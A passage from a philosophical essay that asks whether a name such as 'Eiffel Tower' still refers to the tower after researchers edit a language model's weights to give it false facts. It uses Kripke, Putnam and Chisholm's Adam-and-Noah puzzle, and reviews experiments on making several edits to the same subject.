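A causal theorist can't rely too heavily on this intuition, because the theory allows identical systems to refer to different things. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, which Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss, a distant planet is just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both use the word "water" in the same way, but it denotes a different liquid on each planet because the word's history is different.

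A plausible compromise is that the editor's sentence counts as one more human use of the name, and that the editor's intention determines what that sentence is about. Ben's edit then adds one true item about a restaurant to a large body of information about a tower, and the tower is still the dominant source. If he also added the menu, the opening hours and the names of the waiters, and removed what the model had learned about the tower, the restaurant could become the dominant source, and his intention would then matter much more.

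Like Ana, the editors in published experiments choose a subject the model already has information about and give it a false property.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives intentions a larger role. It denies that a model's uses of names are connected to the causal chains behind human uses, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning and a truth value. Its subtitle mentions "design intention". If designers' intentions can give output its meaning, an editor might count as one of the designers.

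Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions explain the meaning of chatbot output. The engineers behind a bank's form letter chose what it would convey, but nobody chose the words a chatbot prints. An edit is a partial exception, because the researcher, Ana, chose "Rome". Her intention can therefore help explain why the edited sentence is about the tower in Paris, but it doesn't explain the sentence about the Vatican, which nobody planned.

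Ben would do better to explain in a prompt what he means. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under an invented name. GPT-4 wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre, although it probably never referred to him in the training text. If that is right, a model can use a name in a new way when someone asks it to, but an edit to the weights contains no such request.

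### What an edited state has the function of doing

A further question is what the model's internal states represent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector inside a model could be about something in the world, independently of how people interpret it. They think some language models meet the conditions for this, including some trained only on text, but they don't claim that such models understand anything.

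In a 2026 version of their account, which Rhee summarises, an internal state must meet two conditions to represent a thing. It must stand in a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that it carries information about it, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes errors possible, because something can have a function and fail to perform it. A fuel gauge with a jammed needle still has the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank, so we can say it shows the wrong amount.

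The account may not apply to GPT-J, the most famous edited model. In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière particularly have in mind models that went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. As Lederman and Mahowald read them, this training matters because the raters pass on a standard of truth. GPT-J never had it. On that reading, GPT-J's states may not have represented the tower even before the edit, though those of LLaMA 2 chat, another model in the editing experiments, may have.

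Where the account does apply, an edit could leave the state with the function of carrying information about where the tower is but make that information wrong, like jamming the needle of a fuel gauge. Or it could put in place a state that never had that function, like covering the gauge with a picture of a gauge that reads "full". The picture doesn't misreport the fuel level, because it never had the function of reporting it.

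ROME's change to the weights is somewhat like the picture. An optimizer selected the new value because it makes "Rome" likely after the tower's name. If the tower had stood in Lyon, people would have written so, and the unedited model would probably have learned to print "Lyon". The edited model would print "Rome" in either case, so its answer about the city no longer carries information about where the tower is.

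The edit changes only part of what the model produces from the name. The new value is the old one plus a correction, and the other layers still contribute what they learned in training. Suppose an edited model still gives the tower's correct height. If the tower had been 400 metres high, the model would probably have printed 400. To that extent, the state still carries information about the tower, and training gave the state whatever function it has.

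The correct description depends on what we count as the state. If the state is the whole vector that the model computes at the end of the name, it most likely kept its function and misrepresents the tower's location. If the state is only the part of that vector responsible for the city, the edit arguably replaced it with something that has a different function. The model would then still represent the tower but no longer represent its location, even though it outputs one.

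Neither description introduces a second tower. A state can't carry information about an Eiffel Tower in Rome, because no such tower exists for it to be causally related to. An edit that attached all of Tokyo Tower's history to the name "Eiffel Tower" is harder to classify. The new states would carry information that came from Tokyo Tower, but carrying it would be their function only if the editing process counts as the right kind of selection.

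### The price of such durable reference

If a name denotes whatever its causal chain began with, then it denotes the tower in Paris whether every related fact changes correctly, none does, or the model's answers are mostly noise. Ripple results are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the name still refers to the tower. The functional account has a milder version of this problem. A part can keep its function after it stops working, so even a large loss of correct answers does not show that a state no longer represents the tower.

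This isn't a flaw if the question is only about the printed name. A guidebook with a misprint that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is still about the tower in Paris, and readers don't need to check its other pages for consistency to know that.

The argument from causal history has a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use it to learn about the edited model. Rhee accepts that a chain of uses can connect a word to its referent, but points out that this does not explain how the model organises information about the referent. Two models could inherit the same name even if only one of them connects it with "the tower built for the 1889 fair".

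The dominant-source version is less durable, since a large enough edit can change what the information is about. But the evidence for such a change would come mainly from outside the model. To know whether the stored information was now about Tokyo Tower, someone would have to find out where the researchers got the facts they put in.

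## How many attributes can change, and which ones

Some edits give the Eiffel Tower attributes it could have had, while others give it attributes it seems it could not have had. Its builders could have put it in Rome, but it is hard to see how it could have been a bridge, let alone a symphony. Someone might conclude that the name "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the same thing after an edit that changes the tower's city, but must refer to something else after an edit that says it is a bridge.

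That conclusion confuses whether a thing with the edited attributes could be the tower with whether the name "Eiffel Tower" still denotes it. The name can still denote the tower even if nothing with those attributes could be the tower, because people can say impossible things about an object. A child who says that nine is an even number has said something impossible about nine. If the child's word "nine" had switched to denoting eight, the child would be right. Similarly, if "The Eiffel Tower is a bridge" is impossible, that is only because the name denotes a certain tower. If the edit had made the name denote some bridge, the sentence would be true.

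### Adam and Noah exchange attributes

Chisholm (1967), in *Identity through Possible Worlds*, asks how much an object can differ from one possible world to another and still be the same object. According to the Bible, Adam lived for 930 years and Noah for 950. Chisholm imagines a world in which Adam lives for 931 years and Noah for 949. Each further world adds a year to Adam's life and takes one from Noah's, until Adam lives for 950 years and Noah for 930. They then exchange their names letter by letter, and after that everything else.

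The last world seems exactly like ours, except that its first man is the one we traced from Noah. If Adam can survive one small change, it seems reasonable that he can survive each of the others, and because identity is transitive, he must then survive all of them together. But nobody in the last world has a quality that distinguishes it from ours. Chisholm asks whether God could have had a reason to create one of these worlds instead of the other.

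The only solution Chisholm sees is that each thing has a set of essential properties, which it has in every world where it exists and which nothing else could have in full. If Adam has such a set, then at some point in the series of changes we no longer have Adam, but Chisholm can't say where. Being the first man may be one of Adam's essential properties, but if he could have lived a year longer, it is unclear why he couldn't have had ancestors. Chisholm thinks there is no procedure for finding out which of Adam's properties are essential, or whether any are.

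The argument's small steps may seem suspect, as they do in the argument that a man never becomes bald because losing a single hair can't make the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* gives a version without them. Suppose that Adam and Noah have the same essential properties. Then any way Noah could have been is a way Adam could have been, including the way Noah actually was. So Adam could have had Noah's entire life.

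The philosopher Nathan Salmon answers puzzles of this kind by denying that whatever is possibly possible is possible. On his view, each world in the series is possible relative to the one before it, but the last world is not possible relative to ours. Ramachandran reports an objection from David Lewis, who asks what right we have to ignore such worlds, since they are still possible in some sense.

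### The same exchange as a series of edits

Suppose ten of a model's facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its city, height and opening year, differ from the corresponding facts about Tokyo Tower. Researchers swap these facts one pair at a time and leave the facts that the towers share unchanged. After ten swaps, the model gives all of Tokyo Tower's attributes for "Eiffel Tower" and all of the Eiffel Tower's attributes for "Tokyo Tower".

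The table shows what "Eiffel Tower" denotes after one, five and ten exchanges. For cluster theory, all ten descriptions have equal weight. The last row is for a person who supposes, one step at a time, that the tower had these other attributes.

| View | One exchange | Five exchanges | Ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster theory | Tower in Paris | Nothing definite, since each tower fits half the descriptions | Tower in Tokyo |
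| Causal-historical theory | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris |
| Stipulation | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris, though the supposition may be impossible |

After the full exchange, all twenty edited sentences are true according to cluster theory and false according to the causal-historical theory. On cluster theory, each name now refers to the other tower, so the model has swapped the names but has no false information about either tower.

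A cluster theorist can avoid a contradiction like the one that may arise in Adam's case by denying that reference survives every small edit. If the descriptions have equal weight, the fifth exchange removes the majority for the tower in Paris and the sixth creates one for the tower in Tokyo. If some descriptions have more weight than others, the order of the edits can determine when the referent changes, though oddly it has no effect on what the final referent is.

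In the original story, Adam and Noah also exchange names, but the edits leave this part out. A locate-and-edit method can't easily exchange names, because it uses the name to find where to write the new fact. If researchers did exchange the names too, the model would treat "Eiffel Tower" exactly as it did before any of the edits. The information now under that name would have started out as the model's record of Tokyo Tower, much as the Adam of the last world started out as Noah. Under both theories of names, though, "Eiffel Tower" would denote the tower in Paris. Only someone who followed the internal record, and ignored both its content and its name, would think that anything had changed.

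### Stipulating which object we mean

Kripke says that possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". When someone asks what would have happened if Richard Nixon had lost the 1968 election, the question is about Nixon because the speaker asked about him. If we instead looked at a possible world from a distance, like a foreign country, we could see that a man there has red hair but not that he is Nixon, so we would need a test for recognising him by his qualities. Kripke thinks that puzzles about identity across possible worlds often rest on this misleading picture.

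The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to talk about the past. Someone who says that Angela Merkel was once a baby doesn't need a way to pick her out from the other babies of the time.

Stipulation settles whom a question is about, however, but it can't make what we suppose about that person possible. If people could not have had different parents, as Kripke believes, then supposing that Bertrand Russell was a playwright also means supposing that a child of Russell's actual parents was a playwright, even if the speaker doesn't know who they were. Likewise, we can stipulate that we are asking whether Adam could have had the whole of Noah's life, but the answer may still be no.

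A prompt that begins "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower" stays about the tower in Paris through all ten exchanges, because its writer has stipulated which tower it is about. Stipulation helps less with edits to the weights, because the edited model produces false sentences as if they were true.

### The tower's city, its origin and its kind

Kripke rejects the demand for a test, but he agrees that some properties are essential. Queen Elizabeth II could have been a pauper, he thinks, but she could not have been the daughter of Mr. and Mrs. Truman. The Trumans might have had a daughter who looked like her and even became Queen of England, but that would have been another woman. Similarly, someone could have made a table out of ice from the Thames that looked just like the wooden table in his lecture room, but it would not have been that table.

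He sketches an argument for this claim about origins. Suppose workers made table B from one block of wood and could also have made a table D from another block at the same time. If they had made both, B and D would have been two tables. Things that are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in all, so D would not have been B even if the workers had made D alone. The argument requires that making one table doesn't affect whether the workers can make the other.

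The same argument applies to the tower. A rival firm could have used different iron to build an identical tower in Lyon while Eiffel's company built the one in Paris, and there would then have been two towers. So if the rival's tower had been the only one, it still would not have been the Eiffel Tower, however closely it matched the real one.

As for kind, Kripke says that if the block of wood had become a vase, the table would never have existed. By this reasoning, if Eiffel's company had used its iron for a bridge, the Eiffel Tower would never have existed. Philosophers disagree about whether things belong to their kinds essentially. A talk from the Oxford Philosophical Society lists Kripke, Kit Fine, E. J. Lowe and David Wiggins among those who think they do, and Lewis and Penelope Mackie among those who don't.

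These claims are about how a thing could have been, not what we could discover about it. Kripke points out that it would not be contradictory to announce that the Queen really was the Trumans' daughter, or even a cleverly built automaton. The announcement would be about her, and we would have been wrong about her all along. The table applies his views to several edits.

| Edit | Could the tower have been like this? | Could people discover that it is like this? |
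|---|---|---|
| It is in Rome | Yes | Yes |
| A Roman firm built it | Yes, if the firm used the same iron | Yes |
| It came from different iron | No | Yes |
| It is a bridge | Probably not | Perhaps, if everyone has misunderstood the structure |

The edit to the builder is less drastic than it looks, because the argument about origins concerns what the tower was made from, not who made it. The edit to the kind can also be read more mildly, as saying that engineers laid the tower across the Seine last year and now use it as a bridge. The question is then whether the tower survived the conversion, which Kripke treats as separate from whether it could always have been a bridge.

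On the causal-historical theory, the name still denotes the tower after any of these edits. On cluster theory, each edit weakens the case that the name still denotes the tower, in proportion to the weight of the description it changes. That weight needn't depend on whether the property described is essential to the tower. For example, the tower's particular iron may be essential to it, but few people could say where the iron came from, while most would first mention that the tower is in Paris, which is not essential. Kripke insists that the properties a thing has in every possible situation have nothing to do with the properties people use to identify it.

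Chisholm similarly argues that the police can know who robbed a bank without knowing the robber's essential properties. Otherwise, they would have to settle a question in metaphysics before they could be sure they knew who the thief was. An edited model also doesn't need to get the tower's essential properties right to identify it.

### Why an edit to the kind is a special case

Unlike an edit to the city, an edit to "is a bridge" raises what philosophers call the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as". Suppose someone points at the new tower in Paris and gives it a name. The gesture also points at a quantity of iron, at one girder, and at the tower as it is that afternoon. Something besides the gesture has to determine that the name belongs to the tower and not to any of these.

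Kripke discusses Peter Geach's view that a person giving something a name must use a term for the kind of thing it is. Someone who points at Nixon has to say "I use 'Nixon' as a name of that man", or hearers might think that the name belongs to his nose. If Geach is right, the causal chain starts with a small piece of description. The Eiffel Tower's location could be discovered later, but the naming would have depended on the word "tower". Someone might then argue that if a model no longer treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower, its uses of the name no longer refer to the Eiffel Tower.

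Kripke replies that even if people use a kind term to name something, the term might be false of it. Lot could have named his guests believing they were men, when they were in fact angels. He adds that few speakers learn a name by watching someone point. He imagines a mathematician's wife who overhears her husband mutter "Nancy" and wonders whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group (a kind of mathematical object). He thinks that she still refers to something definite when she uses the name.

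A model that learned "Eiffel Tower" from text is more like someone who learned the name "Nancy" from other people than like the person who pointed at Nancy and gave the name. If the learner can refer to Nancy without knowing what kind of thing Nancy is, the edited model's words can plausibly refer to the tower even when the model is wrong about what kind of thing the tower is. The tower was also named long ago, and editing a model can't change what the name was given to.

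These replies leave open how wrong users of a name can be about what kind of thing it names. Kripke suggests Geach might do better with more cautious terms. A term like "structure" would cover both a tower and a bridge, but not a symphony. An edit that made the Eiffel Tower a symphony would therefore be a harder case for anyone who thinks users of a name need some idea of what kind of thing it names.

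The qua problem also arises for the model's internal states, where no naming ceremony can settle it. Every sentence about the tower in the training text is causally connected with its iron as well, so a causal connection alone doesn't explain why a state would represent the tower and not the iron. One plausible answer is that the model uses the state to predict the sort of thing people write about towers, such as when they open and who climbs them. An edit to the kind could disrupt exactly this use. (ROME's "essence" term would work against such an edit.)

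### Experiments that change several facts about one subject

If there were a limit on how much an entity could change, edits to it might fail when there were too many of them. Some failures do look like this. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) took 100 facts about various people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and attached all of them to the name "John Smith". For comparison, they attached the same facts to 100 different names. For example, one edit made the physicist Dennis W. Sciama the doctoral advisor of John Smith, and the matching comparison edit made him the advisor of Paul Morand.

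They then made each set of 100 edits in a single batch. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name | Fine-tuning, 100 names | Fine-tuning, one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 23 | 26 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 73 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 23 | 28 |

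MEMIT's success rate fell sharply with only two edits to John Smith and was below 50% with ten. The drop at two edits is a reason to doubt that edits failed because they would have changed Smith's identity, since we don't usually think that changing two facts about a man makes him someone else.

Dong and colleagues blame the keys. Like ROME, MEMIT takes its key from the subject's name, so all the edits to John Smith have the same key k when the sentences start with his name. Each edit asks for a different value, but a matrix can return only one value for each key. If v̄ is the average of the n requested values, putting n identical keys into MEMIT's formula for a single layer gives

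Ŵk = Wk + [nb / (1 + nb)] · (v̄ − Wk), where b = kᵀC⁻¹k.

When nb is large, the new value is close to v̄. For example, if one edit has the target value (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the matrix returns a value close to (0.5, 0.5), which may produce neither answer.

Keys that are merely close together cause a milder form of the same problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proves a general result that, for two facts, comes down to

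‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖Ŵ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values have to be 1 apart, the matrix must stretch some vectors at least tenfold. If the keys are identical, the values must be too.

MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for a single value vector that makes all the new answers likely. One vector can help answer questions about both John Smith's father and his employer because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. Merging roughly doubled the success rate at 100 edits, but between 29% and 49% of the edits still failed. Perhaps one vector at the end of a name can't hold that many new facts, or perhaps the search didn't find the best vector.

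Changing the wording gives better evidence that the keys are responsible. When the relation comes before the name, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the key reflects those earlier words as well as the name. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average distance between keys rose from 0 to 10.5, and edits succeeded more often when the keys were farther apart. Both wordings were about John Smith, so a limit on how much one entity can change would not explain the difference.

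The fine-tuning results also fit this explanation, because success was about the same with one name as with 100. They are weaker evidence, though, since fine-tuning often failed even with different names. The choice of name also complicates the results, because many people are called John Smith and the models may never have represented a single person under that name.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested a much wider range of subjects. Their benchmark has 22,064 edits to 4,503 people, buildings, films and other subjects, with 3 to 13 edits for each. They compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits had the same subject. Methods that were less effective to begin with showed little difference.

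Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits were undoing earlier ones by making a series of edits in which the first and last had either the same subject or different subjects. The first edit survived much less well when the last one had the same subject. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two edits to one subject were almost identical, and the first edit was again much less likely to succeed.

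One set of edits in the benchmark concerns *Double Xposure*, a 2012 film by Li Yu. The edits move its location from China to Głogów County, change its year to 1910 and make it 15 minutes longer. These attributes apparently don't come from any other film, so even if every edit succeeded, the result would be a jumble, not an exchange like Adam and Noah's.

Neither team tried to swap all the facts of two entities, and it is unclear whether anyone has. With ordinary MEMIT edits, a swap of the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower would run into the problem of shared keys by the second fact. Researchers could instead exchange the towers' values directly. If k₁ and k₂ are the keys for the two names, they would look for a new matrix such that

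Ŵk₁ = Wk₂ and Ŵk₂ = Wk₁.

Each key would then have only one required value, and the exchange would swap everything this layer contributes about the two towers, including facts nobody thought to list. The other layers would still contribute their original information about each tower, so the researchers would probably have to repeat the exchange in many of them.
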